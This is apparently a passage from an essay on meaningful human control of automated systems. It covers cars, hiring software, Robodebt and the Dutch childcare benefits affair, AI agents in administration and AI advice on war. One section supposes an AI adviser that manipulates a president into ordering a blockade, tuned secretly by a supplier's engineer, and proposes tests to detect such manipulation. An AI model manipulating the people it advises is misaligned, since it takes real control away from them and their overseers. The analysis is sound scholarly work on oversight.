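Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's suggestion of separate lanes shows how tracking can improve without changing the car. Suppose a car responds correctly in 999 of every 1,000 encounters with other vehicles, but in only 90 of every 100 with cyclists. On a street where a fifth of its encounters are with cyclists, it will make about 21 mistakes in 1,000 encounters. If the city gives automated cars a lane that cyclists cannot enter, the same car will make about one. It is no better at responding to cyclists, but it no longer encounters the reasons it sometimes fails to respond to. Tracking here depends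 on the car, the lane and the barrier together, and gets worse again if somebody removes the barrier.

Confining a car to a lane resembles keeping a robot in a cage, and one might call it safety engineering. Unlike the caged robot, the car still has to respond to other vehicles, traffic signals and ambulances, so the lane reduces the task of tracking but doesn't replace it.

Lanes also impose burdens, and somebody has to decide who bears them. Mecacci and colleagues quote a European Commission expert group, which said in 2020 that automated vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users, not the other way around. A barrier that sent every cyclist on a long detour would improve the car's tracking by inconveniencing the cyclists.

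For the many city streets where separation isn't practical, Mecacci and colleagues sketch a zebra crossing where the reasons of four groups count, ranked from lowest to highest: pedestrians, vehicle users, vehicle designers and the road authority. The lowest group's reasons prevail unless they conflict with those of a higher group, as in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample rule for cars.

A pedestrian who crosses lawfully gets priority, and a driver who tries to push through loses control of the car. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing to hold up traffic, control passes to the driver, who may honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian. The driver still may not run the pedestrian over, because the road authority's reasons continue to apply. The proximity scale alone doesn't rank pedestrians above drivers, since both are about equally close to what the system does. Mecacci and colleagues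 put pedestrians first because they are more vulnerable.

The tracing condition causes some difficulty at the crossing. Mecacci and colleagues write that designers must make sure the system never responds to the reasons of anyone who lacks the knowledge and awareness a controller needs. Taken literally, this means a car shouldn't respond to a four-year-old who steps into the road. Presumably they would say that the car stops because the road authority wants it to protect children, so the child doesn't have to be a controller. This is a good answer, but it could apply to adult pedestrians too, and then the authority has much of the control that the scheme seems to give those pedestrians.

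Mecacci and colleagues call their case "necessarily sketchy", and they collected no data on it. They have better evidence for the problem they want to solve, citing several studies that found drivers become inattentive when a car leaves them too little to do. Those studies support their doubts about making the driver responsible for constant supervision, but don't show that their crossing would work.

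### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the two conditions into something that engineers could use. They propose four properties for any system in which humans and AI work together:

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays inside it.
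2. The humans and the AI have suitable and compatible representations, or models, of what they are dealing with.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The idea of a domain comes from the car industry, where manufacturers specify the roads, weather and other conditions an automated car is designed for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the moral question of where it ought to operate. They give the example of a hammer, which can injure someone but ought to be used to drive nails.

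Two imaginary systems illustrate the properties. One is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, as its advertising emphasises. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road at all times and take over when an alarm sounds. The car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention. This design is poor by the requirement of proportion because the driver bears a heavy responsibility that both the car and its advertising make harder to fulfil.

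The other system screens job applicants. Candidates record answers to set questions, and a program scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It was trained on interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. Everyone who scores above a threshold set by the employer goes through to the next round. Neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation, and the candidates don't see their scores.

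The employer hopes the program will increase diversity. But a program trained on the existing staff may simply select people who talk and smile like them, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow. The employer's reason would then have little effect on who gets through, and without explanations, probably nobody would notice.

Hiring also lacks the settled norms of the battlefield. The law forbids some reasons for rejecting a candidate, but it doesn't determine who is best for the job. Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to single out a best option, and that this makes both conditions harder to meet. Suppose one candidate has more experience, another learns faster, and neither is better overall. The program will still rank one higher, perhaps because of a weighting an engineer chose without much thought. The employer could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what the program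 should do with close cases, such as sending them to a human.

Final authority over the decision may not help much. In an example that Kozlovski discusses, a manager named Herbert rejects an applicant because an accredited program recommends doing so. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for trusting it and cannot see how it reaches its recommendations. Kozlovski reports an argument that Herbert isn't to blame for the discrimination, because he lacked the knowledge that blame requires. His firm's chain of command clearly leads to him, but he doesn't understand what he is approving.

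Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at the four properties by brainstorming, grouping their ideas into themes and condensing the result. The properties are sensible and would catch obvious faults in both scenarios, but the scenarios are imaginary, so they can't show whether engineers who follow the properties build better systems.

### A general framework, and a scientific one

Calvert's 2025 framework is for all kinds of autonomous systems. To develop it, he reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with related concepts, and drew principles from the comparison, but he did not run a trial on a working system. The framework arranges a system's parts, and the people around it, by how closely they influence the technology.

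His review shows that the conditions have been extended unevenly. Surgical robots usually follow the surgeon's hands in real time, so the surgeon controls them in the ordinary sense and the two conditions have added little. Research on driving has gone further, and Calvert and several colleagues have proposed a score for how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. The score makes designs easier to compare, but researchers would still have to test whether cars with higher scores injure fewer people, or whether their victims can more easily find out who is responsible.

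The application furthest from weapons is in science. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts both conditions to ask whether scientists who use machine learning still control their own research. In his version, tracking means that a method responds to the standards of the relevant discipline, and tracing means that at least one scientist can explain by those standards how the method reached its result. Biologists who copy DNA with a polymerase chain reaction satisfy the tracking condition if every step follows their field's current benchmarks, and the tracing condition if one of them can explain how the result came about.

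A neural network may fail to track these standards. Ratti describes one that sorts medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" using non-medical information that somebody left in the image by mistake. Tracing is harder when the network constructs its own features from the data. A psychiatrist who chooses to measure the thickness of the cortex can explain why, but it may be hard to say what a network's feature represents, or whether it reflects anything psychiatrists care about.

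Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, so scientists have more of it when they meet the conditions more fully. He also notes that a drone or a tank has clear boundaries, while what scientists want to control may be an instrument, a method or a whole project. He calls all of these "scientific items" and admits that the label is vague. The vagueness is a problem because we can't say whether a system responds to the right reasons until we know what belongs to it.

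His version of tracing also leaves out half of the original condition. The scientist has to understand how the result came about, but she doesn't have to know that others may hold her responsible for its effects. This is reasonable if the aim is reliable knowledge, but a hospital that used the same network to diagnose patients would need someone who also knows that others may hold them responsible.

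## AI in public administration

A government office has usually settled who is responsible for what, unlike a hospital with a new diagnostic network. Its staff know who decides a claim, who signs the decision and who hears the complaint, and legislators have written down the reasons staff may act on. Tracking requires a set of relevant reasons and tracing requires an identifiable human, so public administration looks like the civil setting where both conditions should be easiest to apply.

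Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, call the ideal behind this arrangement legality. In continental Europe, it means that officials may act only on the basis of a law that sets a standard for the content of their decisions, and that they must apply that standard. Superiors, objection procedures and courts check that they do. But these checks developed to restrain officials who decided individual cases, and Bovens and Zouridis found that some large agencies had hardly any such officials left.

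### From caseworkers to designers

Officials in the Dutch system of student grants originally had a great deal of freedom. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The department introduced computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and after 1986 clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A human assessed the application only if the student objected.

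Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. These people decided, once for everybody, what a vague term in the law meant, which exceptions to include and which other databases to connect. For example, they built one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses into the student finance software, and an administrative court rejected that interpretation.

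This shift helps tracking in some ways. The software doesn't know about the student's car or the girl's sewing, so those facts can't affect the grant. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But the software responds only to reasons its designers anticipated. A caseworker who misreads a rule makes mistakes only in her own cases, and a colleague may notice that his decisions differ from hers. If a designer misreads it, every claimant in the same position gets the same wrong decision, so comparing their cases doesn't reveal the error.

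Automation can also change which reasons count. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Legislators then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and cameras and computers began to issue fixed fines. A missing sign no longer reduced the fine, because the law didn't allow it and the agency wasn't equipped to consider it. The new system may track the law almost perfectly, but only because legislators removed some of the reasons that would have been difficult for machines to process.

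The effect on tracing is mixed too. An agency can train 20 designers more thoroughly than 2,000 caseworkers. But the designers may never meet a claimant, and the help-desk staff who do may not know how the software produces its decisions. Knowledge can easily end up divided between them, as it is between programmers and commanders. A designer who thinks she is only converting a law into code may also not realise that citizens could hold her responsible for the result.

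Links between agencies add to the difficulty. Bovens and Zouridis point out that if a grants office starts using the tax authority's data, the two come under pressure to harmonise what they count as income, which is a political choice. They were writing only about agencies that handle thousands of cases under detailed rules, and they left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. Social security fits their description well, and the trouble in Australia began with this kind of link.

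### Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people who had received too much in social security. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records covered longer periods. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, therefore spread a person's income evenly over the fortnights, a step called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't do so adequately, the government demanded repayment and sometimes took the money from their tax refund or bank account.

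Robodebt's debt calculation was simple automation, with no machine learning. The official inquiry described it as an "extremely rigid" set of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

In a hypothetical case, Nadia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights makes it appear that she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work.

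Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. Nadia would have been entitled to only A$200 if her income had been A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,200. Ben does owe A$5,200, because he earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid this income while claiming the full benefit for the last 13.

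| | Real income in each claimed fortnight | Averaged income | Real debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| Ben | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |

The calculation treats them alike because it leaves out when they earned the money, which is what distinguishes them. It fails Nozick's sensitivity condition because it finds a debt even though Nadia owes nothing.

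Many people were in Nadia's position. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have found it obvious that many recipients have casual or intermittent work. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, social policy professor Peter Whiteford noted that legislators had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. Income averaging was therefore least reliable for people who had taken the kind of work the law encouraged.

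If Nadia could send in her payslips, she would arguably be part of the socio-technical system, which might then track her income even though averaging alone could not. This would work only for people who received the letter and could answer it. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so some would have needed payslips that were years old, or help from an employer who had since closed. For those who couldn't reply, the result depended on their record-keeping. In 2021 the court declared that a debt was not valid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate or anything else to support that assumption.

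### The savings target and the statute

It is less obvious whether Robodebt tracked anybody's reasons. The software responded only to the data officials fed it, but the wider arrangement of ministers, officials and software did respond to a wish to save money. If ministers had lost interest in the savings, officials would presumably have stopped averaging incomes. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure. In the preface to the inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable how little interest people had shown in the scheme's legality and how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings.

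A system can respond to a goal without achieving it, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later reduced the debts to zero and settled a class action for about A$112 million. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement that added A$475 million in compensation.

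Testing whether the scheme tracked the statute would normally mean imagining how it would have behaved if somebody had pointed out the legal problem, but in this case people did. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions, and the government received legal advice that it was unlawful. Justice Beach concluded in the 2026 judgment that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. Officials did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, the month the class action began. Because the scheme took two and a half years to respond to a plain legal reason, it did not track that reason in any sense that would help the people who received the bills.

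Robodebt tracked a motive of the people who ran it, but not the law that should have limited them. As with the unlawful commander, whether it met the tracking condition depends on whether "reasons" means motives or good reasons. Choosing between these meanings seems easier in administration, because an office gets its powers only from the law. A savings target can be a good reason to look for overpayments, but the law determines what counts as one.

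### Who understood Robodebt?

Ministers and senior officials were at least in a position to understand the scheme. In 2021 Justice Murphy distinguished between proving that they should have known that averaging was unreliable and proving that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he saw little evidence of actual knowledge. After new evidence emerged from the royal commission, the applicants added a claim of misfeasance in public office, alleging knowledge of the unlawfulness or reckless indifference to it. The parties settled that claim, so no court has decided it after a trial.

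Some of the people who approved the scheme were told less about it than others. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the proposal to cabinet did not disclose income averaging. The ministers therefore lacked the most important fact about how the scheme would work, although they could have asked.

If the tracing condition requires only that someone be in a position to understand the system, Robodebt met it throughout. If someone must actually understand the system, Robodebt probably met the condition by 2017, when the legal advice and tribunal decisions had accumulated. Either way, the people in charge could not plausibly claim that the system's behaviour had surprised them. Robodebt therefore illustrates a control gap better than a responsibility gap. Tracing is meant to help prevent harm, but a person can understand a harmful system and still prefer to keep it.

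The absence of humans from individual decisions probably does not fully explain Robodebt's failure. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them, but this finding concerns only the online phase. BTW Media describes a manual version in 2015, the online version from 2016, and later versions with more staff. The Australian Government's response to the inquiry gives figures of 220,439 reviews for the online phase and 928,751 for the two later programmes.

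About four in five of these reviews therefore took place after officials had brought more staff back into the process. The figures don't show how many wrong debts each phase produced, so the extra staff may have made some difference. But they do suggest that adding staff didn't solve the problem. A caseworker who has to use the average whenever a recipient doesn't reply will calculate the same debt for Nadia as the computer.

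### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a learned system, but much of the harm came from a rule that humans applied. Parents in the Netherlands receive advances towards the cost of childcare, and the tax authority later checks whether they were entitled to them. For years it reclaimed a full year's benefit, often many thousands of euros, from parents who had made small mistakes. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

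Suppose a parent receives €10,000 and has to contribute €1,500 herself, but pays only €1,400. A proportionate response might be to reclaim €100, or perhaps 7% of the benefit, to match the share of her contribution she failed to pay. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owed the full €10,000, the same as if she had contributed nothing.

It is harder to say whether this rule tracked the statute than it was in the Australian case. The Australian tribunal kept rejecting income averaging, but the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportionate one. Until then, officials who reclaimed everything were following the court's reading of the law, so they met the tracking condition if tracking means following the official reading of a statute. They did not meet it only if proportionality was a relevant reason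 all along, as the court later accepted.

The machine-learned part was a risk-classification model, which the tax authority used from 2013. It was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

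A model of this kind can fail the tracking condition even when its predictions are fairly accurate. If officials had previously checked foreign parents more closely, they would have found more mistakes among them, and the model would have learned to give foreign parents higher risk scores. The tax authority could have tested whether nationality affected the score by changing only the nationality in a file and comparing the results. Residence status can affect entitlement to a benefit, which is a reason to check that status but not to suspect everyone without a Dutch passport of making mistakes.

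Tracing was difficult because different people held different parts of the relevant knowledge. The model's developers knew which indicators it used. The officials who examined the parents' files did not see why the model had given a high score, and a judge on appeal saw only what the officials had decided. The model influenced which parents the officials investigated, but it did not impose the €10,000 debts. The strict rule determined what happened to parents if an official found a mistake. Replacing the model with a random draw would have spread the harm more fairly, but parents with small mistakes would still have owed the full amount.

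### What the law requires

European law contains several duties that resemble the two conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, and the first will apply from December 2027.

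Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to stop the system, whereas the tracing condition requires somebody to understand the system but doesn't explicitly give that person the power to stop it. However, an overseer could satisfy Article 14 without realising that claimants may hold her responsible, which tracing requires her to understand. Article 14 also covers only AI, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by humans, so a European Robodebt might fall outside it. The tracking condition applies to both kinds of system, and it makes no difference to Nadia whether a neural network or a division by 26 produced her debt.

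Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a public agency to avoid the article by having an official approve each result. The case concerned a lender that had refused a woman credit after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

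It is debatable how much this ruling would have helped the Dutch parents. If officials stopped a benefit mainly because the score was high, the score would probably count as the decision. If they reviewed the file with an open mind and found a real mistake, the score probably wouldn't count as the decision, even though they investigated the parent because of her nationality. The tracking condition would cover both cases because it applies to the choice of whom to investigate as well as to the final decision.

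In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance about what makes human intervention meaningful. Under the guidance, intervention must be more than symbolic, so the person needs the knowledge, time and authority to change the result. This is a better test than whether someone signed the decision, but it applies to the person handling an individual case, who could pass it without knowing how the system treats claimants as a group. The tracing condition requires somebody who does know that, though that person need not review any particular claim.

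The law goes beyond tracing most clearly in the duty to give reasons. Tracing requires only one informed human, but an agency must give each person reasons for each decision. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) adds that when officials have discretion, their reasons must include the considerations that guided how they used it. Robodebt letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, according to Economic Justice Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. If the government had told Nadia in its letter that it was assuming she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, she could have spotted the mistake at once.

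Yet an agency can give reasons without controlling its system, because software can print an accurate explanation on every letter even if nobody in the office understands how it works. Appeals don't guarantee control either. A tribunal can cancel Nadia's debt, but the next claimant will get the same bill unless somebody tells the people who can change the calculation why the tribunal cancelled hers.

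German law is more cautious. According to Mitrou and colleagues, it allows fully automated administrative decisions only if a law permits them and leaves no discretion in interpreting the conditions or choosing the outcome. This keeps machines away from the decisions where it is hardest to say which reasons are relevant. It doesn't ensure that they follow the remaining rules correctly, and when those rules change, a model trained on past decisions will tend to track the old ones. Mitrou and colleagues mention a public body that tried an AI tool for housing benefit applications and gave up because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate incomes in advance.

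### Does human oversight make matters worse?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that many such policies do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight, which he defines as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State allows its agencies some uses of facial recognition if a human meaningfully reviews the high-impact decisions.

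His first objection is that most of the research he reviews suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. His second objection follows from the first. Because the policies treat the human as the safeguard, an agency can justify adopting a faulty tool on the grounds that a caseworker will catch its errors, and then blame the caseworker when she doesn't.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the tracking condition, which doesn't depend on anybody staying alert. An office could find out in an afternoon whether its software distinguishes Nadia from Ben. If it doesn't, the system would fail the condition even if a caseworker had to approve each debt. The criticism applies more to tracing, which also relies on an assumption about what people can understand. An agency could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by sending one official on a training course. If it then announced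 that its system was "under meaningful human control", the announcement would reassure the public in the way Green fears.

Green wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a human wouldn't make it acceptable. The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a public review.

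Requiring the agency to publish its method would probably have helped in Australia, because it could hardly have left out income averaging. Whiteford says he warned about income averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that the government couldn't possibly have used it, so an outside expert could recognise the problem as soon as he knew the method. Publication looks less reliable as a remedy in the Dutch case. Politicians there had wanted a hard line on benefit fraud, and the parliamentary inquiry criticised legislators and judges as well as officials. A public review might have enthusiastically approved the all-or-nothing rule. Even so, publication would have shown parents and their lawyers that nationality was one of the indicators, and they could have challenged its use years earlier.

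The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also proposed institutional remedies. It recommended that new policy proposals come to ministers with legal advice on whether they need legislation, which would make it harder for ministers to approve something they don't understand. It wanted the benefits agency to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. That would create the missing link between Nadia's appeal and the calculation. It also proposed letting independent experts see the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and having a public body audit them.

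People disagree about how much has changed since. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better and may help against wider harms, though this is untested, but do little about the more powerful structural causes. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complains that, more than two years after the inquiry, there had been no progress on the legal framework for automation or the auditing body.

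### Suppliers and AI agents

The designers who now hold much of the discretion may not work for the government. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that public bodies endorse principles such as human oversight but rarely turn them into requirements when they buy AI systems. The supplier then decides what the official sees, when the system requires confirmation and how easily anyone can overrule it. An override button may be useless if the screen is confusing or the official has too little time.

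Abbasi and colleagues suggest writing these matters into the contract and testing them before the agency accepts the system. One of their sample clauses would let a human override any AI recommendation and would require a record of both the recommendation and the final decision. If the records showed that officials had accepted 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations, the agency would have reason to ask whether they were actually reviewing them. The scheme is conceptual and its testing is left to later work, so nobody yet knows whether the clauses improve decisions.

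AI agents could shift discretion again. Suppose an agency uses one to check whether claimants' incomes match their tax records. The agent can request further documents, write to a former employer, and stop when it has enough evidence. Caseworkers used to make these choices, and designers later fixed them in software. With an agent, much depends on how it behaves in each case, which neither designers nor officials have settled beforehand.

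Tracking might improve as a result. An agent that asked Nadia's employer for the dates of her wages would find that she owed nothing, which Robodebt's fixed rules could not do. But it might write to the employer in her case and not in the next one. Publishing the business rules would explain very little, because no written rule would determine that choice. The agency would have to rely on tests with pairs of claimants like Nadia and Ben, and repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model. Abbasi and colleagues want contracts to include an approval process for such changes, which would let the agency run the tests first.

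Someone also needs the authority to correct the system's wrong decisions. The article in The New Daily describes an Australian system in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, and then the system decides again. A new assessment may help if the first one recorded the facts badly. If the facts were right and the system failed to respond to one of them, the reviewer can see the mistake but cannot correct it, and the system will probably make it again.

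## AI in strategy and decisions about war

A claimant can use the statute to argue that an agency decided wrongly, but the law gives much less guidance on whether a government should go to war. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force with a few exceptions, such as self-defence, but a state that may lawfully fight still has to decide whether it should, how long to negotiate first, and what to risk for an ally. Leaders usually form their views on these questions while taking advice. An AI adviser therefore helps to form the reasons it is meant to follow, whereas the ministry in the claims office had settled its reasons before anyone ran the software.

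### From the battlefield to the war room

Most of the debate about military AI concerns weapons and targets. Erskine and Miller (2024), in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, examined the decision to start a war and predicted that AI would inevitably play a part in it, probably soon. Their *Computer says, "war"* (2026) describes two ways this could happen. A state could automate its defences. Two uncrewed vessels might then react to each other at sea until their governments are at war, or a program might respond to a cyberattack before anyone has read the alert. Alternatively, a decision-support system could offer predictions and recommendations to people who make the final decision.

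They cite reported trials of systems that predict an adversary's attacks, and agreements in late 2024 through which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for US defence work. But they concede that a direct role for AI in decisions to go to war is still speculative, so calling it "inevitable" seems too strong. It is still worth working out in advance what control would require, because governments deliberate about war in secret, and the public might not learn that an AI had influenced a decision until long afterwards.

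Having a human sign the order to use force does not by itself remove the four complications that *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) sets out. Machines may displace human judgement, people may accept a computer's output without question, opaque systems may make a decision to fight less legitimate, and chains of command may change.

AI advice could also make a war less likely. In Erskine's report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it could help leaders notice when an adversary is acting out of fear, and when their own moves have caused that fear. They explore this in thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviet Union. Such advice would improve tracking, because a leader who wants to avoid an accidental war would respond to a fact she might otherwise have missed. But thought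 experiments can't show that a system would have identified Soviet fears correctly. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying too heavily on data could displace the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

### What states have promised about nuclear weapons

States have made their clearest commitments about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop, and at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it joined France and the United Kingdom in pledging to maintain human control. In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that calls for human control and involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control such decisions. By January 2026, Erskine and Miller saw an international consensus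 against leaving these decisions to a machine.

These pledges rule out a computer that launches missiles by itself, but they are less clear about AI that only gives advice. The US planning guidance of 2024 extends the promise to every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Read strictly, "informing" would put a human between every important AI analysis and the president. But an analyst who has two minutes to pass on a machine's warning, and nothing to check it against, is much like the person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Erskine and Miller worry that AI could become the main input into a decision that humans still formally make.

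Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's report, suggests limiting what governments use AI-assisted warnings for, with priority given to tasks such as working out how to evade an attack or verifying arms control agreements. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily, because they can find out where a warning goes but not how carefully a president thought about it.

States have promised much less about conventional war. The US-led declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 is mostly about weapons. The 2024 blueprint goes a little further by listing escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks.

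### When the adviser supplies the reasons

Suppose a president favours sanctions against a neighbour that is threatening an island. Over a week of conversations, her AI adviser persuades her to choose a naval blockade instead, and she tells it to send the orders. If she had still preferred sanctions at the end of the week, it would have sent no orders. The system therefore seems to track her reasons, even if it would have talked her into a blockade whatever she had thought at the start.

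The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. A system tracks a leader's reasons if it acts on them and would act differently if they were different.
2. Her reasons, for this purpose, are the ones she has when the system acts.
3. A system that advises her can produce those reasons and then act on them.
4. So it can meet the tracking condition however it produced them.
5. If it produced them by manipulation, she doesn't control what it does.

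So a system can track a leader's reasons without being under her control, which means the tracking test can miss a serious loss of control. This is consistent with the view of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who claim only that tracking is necessary for control.

Rejecting the second premise and counting only the reasons the president had before the conversations would rule out too much, because a president who learns that the neighbour is already withdrawing ought to change her mind. Veluwenkamp's normative reading offers a better reply. If there was never a good reason for a blockade, persuading the president to want one doesn't create a good reason, so the system fails to track the reasons that count. However, advice can also change what there is good reason to do. If the adviser persuades her to promise an ally that she will defend the island, she then has a real reason to defend it,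 which the adviser helped to create.

The ownership requirement in guidance control seems to exclude manipulation, because a president whose adviser has secretly worked on her for a week is much like a victim of brainwashing. But the tracing condition that replaced it is looser, because it requires only one person involved in designing or using the system to have the right understanding. Suppose an engineer at the supplier has tuned the adviser to favour blockades, knowing exactly how it affects the president and that people could rightly blame him for it. He meets the tracing condition, and the adviser tracks the president's motivating reasons, so both conditions hold even though the engineer is in control instead of the president.

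A simple fix would be to require that the leader whose reasons the system tracks also understand how it may change those reasons. This would exclude the engineer's scheme but still allow a leader to knowingly rely on the system. A president who knows that the adviser usually persuades her, and keeps consulting it anyway, has adopted this way of deciding, much like someone who tosses a coin. She is responsible for the blockade, though she may have had little control over whether she chose a blockade or sanctions.

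Good advice and manipulation can both change a leader's mind, so we need some other way to tell them apart. Checking that the adviser's claims are true is not enough, because an adviser can mislead someone by choosing only the accurate facts that favour one side. With a human adviser we might ask about intentions, but it is often unclear what an AI system intends, or whether it intends anything. It seems more promising to vary the facts and the leader's values and see how the advice changes.

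Suppose the neighbour's ships are either about to invade the island or taking part in an exercise, and the president cares most about either the islanders or her alliances. If the ships are on an exercise, a good adviser would steer both presidents away from a blockade. If an invasion is coming, the adviser might lead one to evacuate the island and the other to send the fleet. A manipulative adviser would steer the president towards a blockade in all four cases, using different arguments each time. This example applies the double tracking requirement to the advice as well as the action.

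Nobody can rerun a president's week, but officials could test the adviser in invented crises with other people whose views are known, and record what those people conclude. They could also ask the president to write down her opinion before she first talks to the adviser. The test is less useful when advice changes a person's values. A president who had never thought about the islanders might come to care about them after reading their letters, and few people would call that manipulation.

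### How persuasive AI can be

The circularity problem matters mainly if AI systems are good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either a human or a commercial model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

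The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
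| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

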